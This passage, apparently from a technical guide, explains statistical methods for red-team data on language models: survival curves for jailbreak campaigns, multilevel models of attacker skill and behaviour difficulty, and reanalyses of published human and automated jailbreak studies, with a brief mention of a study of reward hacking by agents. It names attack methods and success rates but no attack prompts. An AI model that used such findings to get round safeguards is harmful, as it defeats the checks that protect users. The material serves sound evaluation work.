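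Kaur is therefore right about the chance that a campaign succeeds, and about the danger of pooling adaptive attempts into one rate. The individual attempts do matter for estimating how long a campaign takes, though the analyst still needs many campaigns to estimate each hazard well. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies this kind of model to conversations of up to eight rounds in which a user tries to talk a language model out of a correct answer. It predicts failure in the next round from features of the conversation so far, such as how far the topic has drifted.

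The hazard, meaning the chance that an attack succeeds at a given step if it hasn't already, is easy to misread. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports results for TAP, an attack that refines its prompts in steps. The first step produced 247 of TAP's 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1. The study concludes that searching deeper brings diminishing returns.

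That may describe an attacker's average return well, but it doesn't show that refinement fails to help against a given behaviour. Attacks succeed on the easy behaviours at the first step, so only harder ones remain for later steps. In the Beta(0.1, 0.9) example, the hazard drops from 10% to 5% to 3.3% over three tries, although every behaviour's p stays the same. Learning raises the hazard and this sorting lowers it, so a log with one campaign per behaviour shows only the net effect. Running several campaigns against each behaviour helps to separate the two.

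In *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), Talokar, Tarun and colleagues applied survival analysis to attacks on AI agents. They used 176 prompts, four versions of each of 44 harmful behaviours. For each prompt, an attacking model tried up to ten plans, each in a conversation of up to ten turns, and stopped at the first success. They plotted the share of prompts broken by the first plan, by the second, and so on.

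To summarise such a curve, they add up its height at every plan from one to ten. If two models both have an ordinary ASR of 60%, but the successful attacks on one all come on the first plan and those on the other all come on the tenth, their scores are 6.0 and 0.6. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) addresses the same problem by subtracting from each success a penalty that grows with the square of the number of steps. That method requires choosing the size of the penalty, whereas readers of the curve can pick their own budget.

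Talokar and colleagues also compared hazards between languages within each behaviour, so that differences in difficulty cancelled out. Against the model Qwen3-Next, the hazard in Telugu was 0.44 to 0.74 times the hazard in English. They attribute this mostly to the model's poor use of tools in Telugu. The margins on their curves are probably too narrow, because they come from a standard formula that treats prompts as independent, while four prompts share each behaviour.

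### Stopping at the first success

Stopping after a success distorts averages over behaviours in the same way that it distorts averages over attackers. Suppose p follows Beta(0.1, 0.9) and testers stop at the first success or after ten tries. The table shows the results a very large log would give.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Successes ÷ all tries | 3.2% |
| Average of each behaviour's own success rate | 14.7% |
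| Success rate on first tries only | 10% |
| Behaviours broken within ten tries | 26% |

The true one-shot rate is 10%, so the rate over all tries is too low and the average of the per-behaviour rates is too high. Stopping doesn't affect the first try, so first tries alone give the correct one-shot rate. The 26% is the correct Top-1 of 10 rate.

The simplest remedy is to try every behaviour the same number of times, continuing after a success. Both averages then equal the one-shot rate in a large log. The beta-binomial model also works when tries stop at the first success, provided its assumptions hold. A behaviour that breaks on try T contributes p × (1 − p)^(T − 1) to the likelihood, which differs from the likelihood of one success in T planned tries only by a factor that doesn't depend on p.

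Survival methods are most useful when some behaviours get more tries than others. Suppose testers try 100 behaviours once and break 20. They have time to retry only 40 of the remaining 80, chosen at random, and break 10 of those. Dividing the 30 broken behaviours by 100 underestimates the success rate within two tries, because 40 of the unbroken behaviours never got a second try. The Kaplan–Meier method multiplies the chances of surviving each try, 80% and 75%, to get 60%, so the estimated success rate within two tries is 40%.

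Statisticians call the 40 unfinished behaviours censored. In the study by Talokar and colleagues, censoring happened only after the tenth plan, so the Kaplan–Meier curve equalled the share of prompts broken so far. The Kaplan–Meier method corrects for earlier censoring only if the unfinished campaigns would have gone like the others, a reasonable assumption when time runs out at random.

Other stopping rules break that condition. In *ADVERSA* (2026), a conversation ends at a jailbreak, after ten rounds, or when the attacking model refuses twice in a row to write another prompt. An attacking model may refuse more often when the behaviour is more harmful, and the target may also resist those behaviours more strongly. If so, treating the refusals as ordinary censoring would overstate how often the attack would succeed if it continued. A conversation that ends because the attacker refuses counts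 as a failure when testers are measuring how often this attacker breaks this target within ten rounds. To measure how the target would fare against an attacker that never refuses, they need a different attacker.

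## How does a multilevel model of attack success work?

A multilevel model is a regression that gives each attacker, strategy and behaviour its own deviation from the average. It simultaneously estimates how much of the variation in attack success comes from attackers, from strategies and from behaviours, whereas clustered standard errors only correct the margin of error around an ASR. The model can use logs in which some attackers made far more attempts than others.

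### From logistic regression to random intercepts

The simplest version is logistic regression, which works with log-odds instead of probabilities. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its log-odds are

logit(p) = ln[ p ÷ (1 − p) ].

A probability of 25% means odds of 1 to 3, or log-odds of −1.1. Log-odds can take any value, so a regression can add up several effects without predicting a probability below 0% or above 100%. Log-odds of L correspond to a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−L)). Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a success rate from 1% to 2.7%, from 10% to 23%, or from 50% to 73%.

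Suppose a team attacks two target models, X and Y. Let T be 0 for attempts on X and 1 for attempts on Y. A plain logistic regression is

logit(p) = β₀ + β₁T.

This gives back the two per-attempt ASRs exactly, and it treats every attempt as independent. To allow for shared attackers, strategies and behaviours, the analyst adds a term for each:

logit(p) = β₀ + β₁T + aᵢ + sⱼ + bₖ.

| Term | Meaning |
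|---|---|
| β₀ | Log-odds of success against X for an average attacker using an average strategy on an average behaviour |
| β₁T | The amount to add if the target is Y |
| aᵢ | How far attacker i is above or below the average attacker |
| sⱼ | How far strategy j is above or below the average strategy |
| bₖ | How much easier or harder behaviour k is than the average behaviour |

If β₀ is −2.2, an average attempt on X succeeds 10% of the time. If the attacker is skilled (+1.5), the strategy is good (+0.7) and the behaviour is hard (−1.0), the log-odds are −1.0 and the chance of success is 27%.

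Statisticians call aᵢ, sⱼ and bₖ random intercepts. The regression treats the attackers' deviations as draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σₐ, which it estimates from the log. Strategies and behaviours have their own standard deviations. Random intercepts suit attackers who are a sample from a wider population. If the strategies are a complete list, the analyst can give each one an ordinary coefficient like β₁ instead.

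Item response theory, which test designers have long used to score exams, has a similar structure. It places a test taker's ability and a question's difficulty on one logit scale (*Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, 2025). In red teaming, the attacker corresponds to the test taker and the behaviours correspond to the questions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) and *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) fit models with random intercepts to attack data.

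### Random slopes for the target model

With random intercepts alone, the gap between X and Y is β₁ on every behaviour. That was not true of the invented test of 100 behaviours, where the two models' ASRs were 90% and 10% on 35 of them, with X the weaker model on 20 and Y on 15. A random slope cₖ lets the gap vary:

logit(p) = β₀ + (β₁ + cₖ)T + aᵢ + sⱼ + bₖ.

Now β₁ is the average gap, and cₖ is how far the gap on behaviour k departs from it.

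Without the slopes, the estimate of β₁ in this test is about −0.26 with a standard error of about 0.11, so Y looks reliably safer. With the slopes, the difference is no longer clear. The observed gap is −4.4 on 20 behaviours, +4.4 on 15 and zero on 65. These gaps average −0.22 with a standard deviation of 2.6, so the standard error is roughly 0.26 and the 95% interval runs from about −0.7 to 0.3. Leaving out the slopes treats a thousand attempts per target as evidence about one constant gap, although the test sampled only 100 behaviours. This is a form of pseudoreplication, and it can occur even in an advanced model.

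Attackers and strategies can have slopes too, for instance if one template works much better on Y than on X. Each slope adds another variance, which can be estimated only if the log records the same attackers, strategies or behaviours against both targets.

### Partial pooling

A multilevel model estimates each attacker's success rate by combining that attacker's record with the average across attackers, which statisticians call partial pooling. Suppose attackers succeed 10% of the time on average, and a new attacker fails all three attempts. The model estimates that person's success rate at somewhere between 0% and 10%. The three failures are some evidence of a below-average rate, but only weak evidence, because someone with a 10% chance per attempt fails three times in a row 73% of the time.

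The arithmetic is easiest if the attackers' success rates follow a beta distribution instead of a normal distribution of log-odds. Let m be its mean and κ the sum of its two parameters, so that the ICC is 1 ÷ (κ + 1). For an attacker with s successes in n attempts,

estimate = (s + mκ) ÷ (n + κ).

This is a weighted average of the attacker's own rate and the overall mean, with a weight of n ÷ (n + κ) on the attacker's own rate. The table uses a mean of 10% and a κ of 10.

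| Record | Own rate | Weight on own rate | Partially pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0% | 23% | 7.7% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% | 91% | 0.9% |
| 2 of 3 | 67% | 23% | 23% |
| 67 of 100 | 67% | 91% | 62% |

The estimate for the attacker with no successes in three attempts moves most of the way to the average, while the estimate for the one with none in a hundred hardly moves. The model also estimates κ from the log. κ is large when attackers' records differ no more than expected by chance, which moves every estimate close to the average, and small when the records differ widely, which gives each attacker's own record more weight.

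A tutorial from Stan, a free program for Bayesian statistics, applies this method to 18 baseball players and their first 45 times at bat in the 1970 season. Their hit rates ranged from 16% to 40%, and the partially pooled estimates ranged from 22% to 32%. The tutorial also lists the players' results for the rest of the season. The raw rates differed from the later rates by an average of 5.9 percentage points, and the partially pooled estimates differed by an average of 3.4.

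Pooling helped, but predicting the same overall average for all 18 players would have done slightly better, with an average miss of 3.1 points. These players were all professionals and differed little. Attackers probably differ more, in which case a single average would do worse. Pooling can also underrate the best performer. Roberto Clemente hit 40% at first and 35% later, but his pooled estimate was 32%. A red team that wants to know how dangerous its strongest attacker is should look at that person's whole interval as well as the pooled estimate.

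### Reading the variance components

The estimated variances of the random intercepts show where differences in success come from. Suppose the software reports the standard deviations below.

| Source | Standard deviation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 1.0 | 1.00 | 15% |
| Strategies | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4% |
| Behaviours | 1.5 | 2.25 | 33% |
| Residual | | 3.29 | 48% |

The last row needs explaining, because a logistic regression has no residual term. Statisticians supply one by imagining a hidden score for each attempt, equal to its log-odds plus random noise. The attempt succeeds if the score is above zero. If the noise follows the standard logistic distribution, this is the same model as before, and the noise has a variance of π² ÷ 3, or 3.29. *Sufficient Sample Size and Power in Multilevel Ordinal Logistic Regression Models* gives the resulting ICC for one kind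 of group:

ICC on the logit scale = σ² ÷ (σ² + π² ÷ 3).

When there are several kinds of group, the correlation's denominator is the sum of all the variances. In the table, the hidden scores of two attempts by one attacker on different behaviours and with different strategies have a correlation of 0.15. If the attempts also share a behaviour, the correlation is (1.00 + 2.25) ÷ 6.79, or 0.48.

The design effect depends on the correlation between actual outcomes, success or failure, so using this logit-scale ICC would give the wrong value. Suppose, for simplicity, that only attackers differ, with a standard deviation of 2 on the logit scale, and that the average attacker succeeds 10% of the time. The ICC is then 4 ÷ 7.29, or 0.55, but the correlation between two outcomes by the same attacker is 0.35. With 25 attempts per attacker, the correct design effect is 9.3, whereas using 0.55 would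 give 14.2.

*The coefficient of determination R2 and intra-class correlation coefficient* (Nakagawa, Johnson and Schielzeth, 2017) describes an alternative residual variance for yes-or-no outcomes, 1 ÷ [p(1 − p)], which depends on the success rate p and is never below 4. In this example it gives an ICC of 0.39, which is closer to 0.35. Published ICCs are therefore hard to compare unless researchers state which residual variance they used.

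### The average attacker and the average over attackers

In the same example, the average attacker succeeds 10% of the time, but the average success rate over all attackers is about 20%.

Suppose three attackers have log-odds of success of −4.2, −2.2 and −0.2. The average log-odds is −2.2, which corresponds to a success rate of 10%. But the attackers' individual success rates are 1.5%, 10% and 45%, which average 19%. This average is higher because a strong attacker's rate can be far above 10%, while a weak attacker's can't be far below it.

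With a normal distribution of attackers, the calculation covers every possible log-odds value instead of three. An analyst can do it by simulation: draw thousands of attackers from the fitted distribution, convert each one's log-odds into a probability, and average the probabilities. A common approximation, which Nakagawa and colleagues credit to Zeger and colleagues, is

average over attackers ≈ 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−L)), where L = β₀ ÷ √(1 + 0.346σ²).

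For β₀ = −2.2 and σ = 2, this approximation gives 19.4%, while the exact figure is 20.3%. Nakagawa and colleagues found another formula more accurate and recommend simulation where no exact solution exists.

The 10% is a conditional probability because it applies to an attacker with a deviation of zero. Half of all attackers have a higher success rate than this, and half have a lower one. The 20% is the marginal, or average, probability. It is the chance of success for an attacker picked at random, so it measures the same thing as the 15% in the log of attackers A to D. Converting β₀ into a probability and reporting it as the ASR would understate that chance by half.

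The fitted distribution also describes attackers the team never recruited. With a standard deviation of 2, the middle 95% of attackers have success rates between 0.2% and 85%, and about one attacker in seven succeeds more than half the time. A developer may learn more from that range than from either average, if log-odds follow a normal distribution.

### Evidence from capability tests

The main published evaluations of multilevel models use tests of capability and question answering, not attacks. In May 2025 the UK AI Security Institute released HiBayES, a method and software package for Bayesian multilevel models. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution over the plausible values of each quantity, and updates it with the data. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) first applied the method to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning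 questions. They estimated accuracy at 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. The average over all questions is about 78% because most of them are reasoning questions, while the multilevel model's estimate of overall performance was midway between the figures for the two subjects.

The simple average is correct for anyone who expects questions in the same mix, just as the 32% is correct for attempts in the same mix as the log. Luettgau and colleagues call the simple average an overestimate, but the multilevel estimate counts the two subjects equally, so it estimates a different quantity.

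The third example from Luettgau and colleagues is closer to red teaming. Four AI models worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, with ten repeats per task and setting. On most tasks, a model either always succeeded or always failed. Luettgau and colleagues estimated how well a binomial model and a beta-binomial model would each predict new data. The beta-binomial model, which lets success rates cluster near 0% and 100%, did better, and they recommend it for tests of agents. Attacks can have the same all-or-nothing pattern, so the recommendation may apply to them too. But part of the advantage may come from the priors, which made it hard for the binomial model's task intercepts to vary enough to produce rates near 0% and 100%.

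They treat two models as equivalent if one model's 95% interval lies entirely inside the other's, which is risky for red-team results. Suppose one target's interval for ASR is 28% to 32% after a thorough test, and another's is 5% to 60% after very few attempts. Under this rule, the two would count as equally vulnerable, although the second target's ASR could plausibly be 10% or 50%. It is safer to calculate an interval for the difference between the two ASRs and check whether it excludes every gap large enough to matter.

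*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a paper at ICML 2026, compares hierarchical models with naive intervals, a bootstrap of single items and a bootstrap of whole clusters. It uses data from question-answering benchmarks and one agent benchmark. Methods that ignored the grouping gave biased estimates that could suggest false differences between models. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the grouping, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. The hierarchical models were less biased on question answering and the most stable on the agent tasks. On those tasks, their estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from the cluster bootstrap.

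Those results favour multilevel models for small tests, but a stable estimate can still be inaccurate, because a strong prior can also keep an estimate stable around the wrong value.

NIST reached a similar conclusion in the report that distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. It fitted mixed models (another name for multilevel models) to the results of 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. On both real and simulated data, well-specified mixed models gave about the same estimates of generalized accuracy as simple averages, but with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions, some of which an analyst can check against the data.

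The mixed models also showed patterns that an average hides. The language models scored about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about tables and the other with logical arguments. On the table task, they were more consistent across repeated answers to the same question, but their results varied more from question to question. Two categories of harmful behaviour with the same one-shot ASR could differ in the same way, and repeated tries would then affect their success rates very differently.

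NIST also found that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. Red teams that label behaviours as easy or hard by judgement should therefore check those labels against estimates of bₖ.

All these benchmarks give every model the same questions. Automated attacks on a fixed list of behaviours have a similar structure, so the results probably apply to them fairly well. The results are weaker evidence about human competitions, where attackers choose what to attack, learn as they go and may rarely succeed.

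### When the software fails

Software fits a multilevel model by searching step by step for the values that best explain the data. Sometimes the search never settles on an answer, and the software warns that the model has failed to converge. Researchers often conclude that the model is too complicated and remove random slopes until the warning disappears.

*Mixed Effects Models are Sometimes Terrible* (Eager and Roy, 2017) tested whether a convergence failure means that a model has unnecessary terms. Eager and Roy generated artificial data from a known model and then fitted the same model with the widely used free package lme4, so unnecessary terms could not cause any failure. Failures were rare with 24 subjects, 24 items and nearly balanced data, but much more common with 30 to 60 subjects and unbalanced data. Bayesian versions of the same models removed the problem almost entirely. An analyst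 who drops a slope after a convergence warning may therefore be dropping a real difference between target models. This is most likely with unbalanced competition logs.

Bayesian software explores the plausible values through a long series of random draws, and it can get stuck when σ is close to zero, because all the deviations must then be tiny too. This happened in Stan's tutorial after the model switched from a beta distribution to normally distributed log-odds, and the software flagged 87 of 10,000 draws as faulty. The tutorial solved the problem by writing each deviation as σ × z, where z has a standard deviation of 1, and by taking smaller steps. The number of effectively independent draws of σ rose from 236 to 3,634. The software reports this number as an effective sample size, but it counts simulation draws, not independent attack attempts.

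A random intercept keeps the estimate finite for an attacker who never succeeds, such as the one who failed 100 times. If every attacker had an ordinary coefficient instead, the best-fitting value for that attacker would be minus infinity.

The situation is different when a target model or experimental condition has no successes at all, because targets and conditions usually have ordinary coefficients. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a study of attacks that use images, one condition had no successes against Claude. The mixed model gave a large contrast for Claude, which the paper treats as purely descriptive. Switching to a bootstrap doesn't help. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) resampled whole groups of attempts 2,000 times, but none of the attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 had succeeded, so every resample gave a rate of zero and the interval had no width.

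### Few attackers and strong priors

σₐ describes how much attackers differ, and a handful of attackers is too few to estimate it well. Even the baseball data, with 18 players and 45 trials each, left κ very uncertain, with an 80% interval from about 25 to 211. A player's own record has a weight of 64% at the lower end of that interval and only 18% at the upper end.

The number of successes also matters. *A simulation study of sample size for multilevel logistic regression models* cites earlier research in which 50 groups of 30 were enough for reliable estimates with continuous outcomes. Its simulations suggest that this may not be enough for yes-or-no outcomes, and that rare outcomes need larger groups. If an attack succeeds 1% of the time, about three in four attackers will have no successes in 30 attempts, so their records contain little information about who is more skilled.

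When the data carry little information, the estimate depends mostly on the prior. In their first two examples, Luettgau and colleagues used a prior for the standard deviations between subjects that puts 95% of its weight below 0.2. They had thousands of answers, which could outweigh it. The same prior would be a strong assumption about attackers. If the average attacker succeeds 10% of the time and the standard deviation is 0.2 on the log-odds scale, 95% of attackers have success rates between 7% and 14%.

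The estimate for attacker A from the example log, who had 30 successes in 60 attempts, can depend heavily on σₐ. Suppose again that the average attacker succeeds 10% of the time. The estimate for A is then 49% if σₐ is 2 and 12% if σₐ is 0.1. In a full analysis, A's record would itself raise the estimate of σₐ, but with only four attackers the prior would still have a strong influence.

The assumed shape of the distribution also affects the estimates. Stan's tutorial fitted the baseball data with both a beta distribution and normally distributed log-odds. The players' estimates ranged from 22% to 32% with the beta distribution and from 24% to 29% with normal log-odds. The two models also had different priors for how much players vary, so the shape may not account for the whole difference.

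A prior can also supply useful information. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example with three tasks, one of which has few questions. A bootstrap interval for the gap between two models included zero, although the models differed. The paper proposes a beta-binomial multilevel model, in which prior information about the tasks reduces the noise from the small task. This works if the prior information is right. With few attackers, the analyst should fit the model with at least two priors for σₐ, one narrow and one wide, and report both results if they differ.

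### When attackers choose their targets

A multilevel model can separate skill from difficulty only if different attackers try some of the same behaviours. Suppose attacker P tries only behaviour 1, attacker Q tries only behaviour 2, and both succeed on half their attempts. P and Q may be equally skilled, or P may be much better and have chosen a much harder behaviour. We can't tell which from the log, because it contains information only about the sum of aᵢ and bₖ. The software will still estimate aᵢ and bₖ separately, but how it divides the sum between them depends on the distributions assumed for them.

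If both also try behaviour 3, and P succeeds 80% of the time and Q 20%, P is more skilled than Q by 2.8 on the log-odds scale. Behaviour 1 must then be harder than behaviour 2 by the same amount. A few shared behaviours can link many attackers in this way, but the links are weak if they rest on only a few attempts.

Random intercepts assume that an attacker's skill is unrelated to which model they attack. If attackers choose their targets and the skilled ones prefer X, some of their skill will look like a weakness of X. The intercepts correct most of this when each attacker has made hundreds of attempts on both models. With only three attempts per attacker, partial pooling pulls each attacker's estimated skill towards the average, so much of the difference in skill remains in β₁.

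The usual remedy is to give each attacker a fixed effect, an ordinary coefficient that limits the comparison to differences within the same person's record. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) uses fixed effects to study how people behave after receiving prompt-injection attacks. It compares attacks with the same text, and attacks that arrived while the same defence was active, which holds the target's skill and choice of model constant. The strictest version adds a fixed effect for the person who sent the attack. After groups with a single observation drop out, 80,802 attacks remain.

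In a logistic regression with a fixed effect for each attacker, attackers who always fail, or who attack only one model, contribute nothing to the estimated gap between models. A small red team would lose too much data this way. A compromise is to keep the random intercepts and add a predictor for the share of each attacker's attempts that went to Y. This separates the gap between models for the same attacker from the difference between people who prefer X and people who prefer Y.

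Neither method helps if attackers choose behaviours that suit them for reasons the log doesn't record. For example, a chemist may attack only chemistry behaviours and do unusually well on them. The log then contains no evidence of how the chemist would do on other behaviours, and the model will probably predict too high a success rate for them. Randomly assigning attackers to behaviours would solve this problem, but few competitions do it.

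### When a simpler method is enough

Generalised estimating equations (GEE) extend cluster-robust standard errors to regression. An analyst fits an equation for the average success rate and uses clustered errors to account for correlation within attackers. GEE doesn't assume that attackers follow a normal distribution, but it needs as many clusters as other clustered methods.

GEE and multilevel models can give different answers even when both are right. Suppose every attacker's log-odds of success are 1 higher against Y than against X, which makes each attacker's odds 2.7 times as high. A multilevel model estimates this ratio. With the earlier standard deviation of 2, the average success rates are 20% against X and 32% against Y. GEE estimates the ratio of the odds calculated from those averages, which is only 1.9. A larger effect from the multilevel model therefore isn't necessarily stronger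 evidence.

*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), a study of cheating by AI agents, shows such a gap in real data. Its mixed model, with random intercepts for the language model and the problem, gives an odds ratio of 9.18 between two experimental conditions. A simpler method that groups the data by language model but ignores the problems gives 7.04. The p-values are almost identical, so the choice of method changes the estimated size of the effect but not the conclusion that there is one.

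A bootstrap can also handle several levels. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), on agents that operate computers, resamples the scenarios, then the configurations within each scenario, and then the individual runs. Resampling at every level tends to overstate the uncertainty, because observed differences between scenarios already include some noise from individual runs. The bootstrap doesn't assume a shape for the distribution, but it gives no pooled estimates for individual attackers.

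If 200 attackers make ten attempts each on one target model and the team wants a single attack success rate, a clustered standard error is enough. A paired comparison is enough when the team tests every behaviour equally often on both targets. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* relies on paired tests within each prompt for its main conclusions and uses its mixed model only as a summary.

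A multilevel model is worth the extra work when the team wants to know how much success rates vary between attackers compared with between behaviours, or how a new attacker is likely to do. It is also useful when many attackers have made only a few attempts each, since their individual rates are too noisy to interpret separately. It can't make up for having only four attackers, as in the example log, and the analyst would do better to show each attacker's record and recruit more attackers.

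## What do human red-team datasets show about differences between attackers?

To estimate how much attackers differ, an analyst needs attempts from many people and a record of who made each one. The crowdworker dataset that Anthropic released in 2022 has both.

### Prolific crowdworkers

In Ganguli and colleagues' data, about 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attempts. They averaged about 620 attempts each, compared with about 28 for each of the other 274 workers. The effective number of clusters is therefore at most about 77. If the ICC between one worker's attempts were only 0.1, the whole dataset would estimate the overall success rate no more precisely than about 760 independent attempts would.

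The workers rated about 35% of their attempts as successful. The average of the workers' individual success rates could be much higher or lower, but the paper doesn't report it. The table shows two invented cases in which everyone within a group has the same success rate.

| | The 50 prolific workers | The other 274 | Rate over attempts | Average over workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific workers do better | 40% | 15% | 35% | 19% |
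| Prolific workers do worse | 30% | 55% | 35% | 51% |

Anyone can work out the true average, because every conversation in the public file has an anonymous worker number.

The second case is plausible because most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, whether or not their attacks succeeded. Ganguli and colleagues noticed that some workers reused a template that asked for insulting terms, changing only the target and the first letter, and suspected that these workers wanted to finish more sets per hour. The first case is more likely in competitions that pay for successes.

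### What the 2022 mixed model controlled for

Ganguli and colleagues tested models of three sizes with four levels of protection. The first was a plain language model, and the second was prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless. The third used rejection sampling: it generated 16 replies and showed the worker the two least harmful. The fourth was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The rejection-sampling models were the hardest to attack. Larger RLHF models were harder to attack than smaller ones, judging by a separate model's harmlessness scores. The prompted models were about as easy to attack as the plain ones.

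Workers were assigned to models at random and didn't know which one they faced. Even so, different people had attacked different models in different ways, which could have distorted the results. Ganguli and colleagues identified three possible confounds: some workers might be more skilled, some might attempt more harmful things, and workers from Mechanical Turk might differ from those hired through a second platform, Upwork. They controlled for all three with a linear mixed model:

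score = target effect + γ × harmlessness of the worker's stated plan + δ × platform + aᵢ.

The score is either the worker's own rating from 0 to 4 or the lowest harmlessness score in the conversation. The target effect covers the model's size, its protection and the interaction between them. Before each attack, workers wrote a short description of their plan, and the harmlessness model also scored this description. As before, aᵢ is a random intercept, with one for each worker.

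Ganguli and colleagues concluded that their main results still held. They don't print the coefficients or the variance between workers, so readers can't see how far the estimates moved. They do plot the workers' intercepts with 95% intervals, and report that some workers were particularly effective and others were not. The plot is good evidence that attackers differed, but it doesn't give an ICC for planning another test.

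The statistical model also assumes that a worker's advantage is the same against every target and constant over time. A worker who is good at provoking a plain model may have no advantage against an RLHF model, and a random slope would allow for that. Workers may also improve with practice. Anthropic built the rejection-sampling and RLHF models with data from earlier attacks on the prompted model, so some workers had probably gained experience by the time they faced the newer models. If that experience helped them, the comparison understates how much harder the newer models were to attack.

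### When the attacker is also the judge

An attacker with a high self-rated success rate may be skilled or may rate their own attempts too generously. To check the ratings, Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 conversations. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Across the attacker and the three reviewers, kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when ratings of 3 or 4 counted as success and lower ones as failure. Among the reviewers alone, it was 0.55 on the success-or-failure scale.

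With agreement this low, an intercept estimated from self-ratings reflects both a worker's skill and how leniently they rate. The plotted intercepts avoid most of this problem because they use harmlessness scores, which come from the same model for every worker. But that model was trained to score harmlessness using the workers' own choices between pairs of replies, so the most prolific workers probably influenced it most.

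### A variance that probably belongs to the annotators

*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, September 2025) reports variances. A team of 26 red teamers wrote 726 prompts in 363 pairs, each with a text-only version and a version with an image. The researchers sent every prompt to four models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Pixtral 12B and Qwen VL Plus. This produced 2,904 responses, which 17 annotators gave 47,408 harmfulness ratings. Because every attacker's prompts went to all four models, no model looked safer just because weaker attackers had tested it.

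The researchers fitted a logistic mixed model with two random intercepts. The table converts their variances into shares, using the residual variance of 3.29 for the logit scale. The shares describe the variation left after the model accounts for the target, the strategy and the other predictors.

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 3.67 | 49.7% |
| "Participants" | 0.43 | 5.8% |
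| Residual | 3.29 | 44.5% |

It is unclear whether the 6% of variation comes from differences between attackers or between annotators. In the main text, the intercepts are for annotators and prompts, but the appendix uses "participant", a word the paper applies to both red teamers and annotators.

The fit statistics in the appendix imply that each row of data was one annotator's rating of one response, which is consistent with the main text. The log-likelihood of −16,515.1 and the AIC of 33,070.2 together imply 20 parameters. The BIC, which adds ln(n) for each parameter, is 33,245.6, so 20 × ln(n) = 215.4 and n is about 47,600, close to the number of ratings. The 0.43 therefore most likely measures how strict the annotators were, in which case the study didn't estimate attacker skill. This isn't certain, because an intercept for each prompt's writer could also be estimated from these rows.

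Each prompt has only one writer, so the variance of 3.67 would then include any differences between attackers. If writers accounted for a quarter of that variance, their skill would have a standard deviation of about 1 on the log-odds scale, and a one-standard-deviation increase in skill would raise a success rate from 10% to 23%. Adding an intercept for the writer would separate differences between writers from differences between prompts, although 26 writers would give only a rough estimate.

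### Sixteen ratings of one response

Having several annotators rate the same response also creates clustering. Each response in Van Doren and Ford's data received about 16 ratings, which mostly agreed (Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, was 0.80). If we treat that alpha as the correlation between two ratings of the same response, the design effect is 1 + 15.3 × 0.8, or about 13. The 47,408 ratings are then worth about 3,600 independent ones, even before we allow for shared prompts and writers.

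The mixed model has no intercept for the response, so it treats the 16 ratings as nearly separate evidence. On prompts with images, GPT-4o had an ASR of 8% and Claude 7%, a difference that is significant at p < 0.001 in the mixed model. If the ASRs count responses, the gap is about four responses out of 363. If four prompts succeeded against GPT-4o but not Claude, and the two models had the same outcome on all the others, a paired test would give a p-value of 0.125. Because of rounding, the true gap could be as large as seven responses, but the lowest possible p-value would then be 0.016.

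No plausible correction would reverse the larger differences, such as the one between Pixtral's overall ASR of 62% and Claude's 11%. For models with similar ASRs, an analyst could reduce the ratings to one verdict per response and compare the models on the same prompts.

If the model had given each of the 726 prompts its own intercept, the difference between text-only and image prompts would have a standard error of at least 1.92 × √(2 ÷ 363) = 0.14, where 1.92 is the standard deviation between prompts. The paper reports 0.07, so the two versions in a pair probably shared one intercept. That is a sensible way to use the pairing, but without a random slope, the model assumes that adding an image has the same effect in every pair, so the reported standard error is probably too small.

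The annotators' strictness matters less for comparing the models. Nearly every annotator rated nearly every response, so a harsh annotator raised all four models' scores. It would matter more if different annotators had rated different models.

### Prompts, conversations and behaviours

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues tested four defended models on 240 behaviours from the HarmBench list. The published dataset, from the company Scale AI, contains 2,912 prompts from 537 successful conversations, so counting prompts instead of conversations gives about 5.4 times as many observations.

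The public file contains only successes. Dividing its 537 successes by its 2,912 prompts gives 18%, and dividing by its 537 conversations gives 100%, but neither is an attack success rate because the failed conversations are missing. The file is still useful for studying how successful attacks work.

The published ASRs count behaviours. Human attackers broke 52%, 75%, 88% and 70% of the 240 behaviours on the four defences, or 685 of the 960 combinations of behaviour and defence. (The public file has fewer conversations partly because the researchers removed sensitive material.)

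Up to three people could try each behaviour, for at most 30 minutes each. A second person started afresh if the first had only partly succeeded, and a third did so if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. The ASR is therefore the success rate of a small team. On RR, the defence with the lowest ASR, attackers succeeded on 124 behaviours in 240 to 720 individual tries, so the success rate per try was between 17% and 52%.

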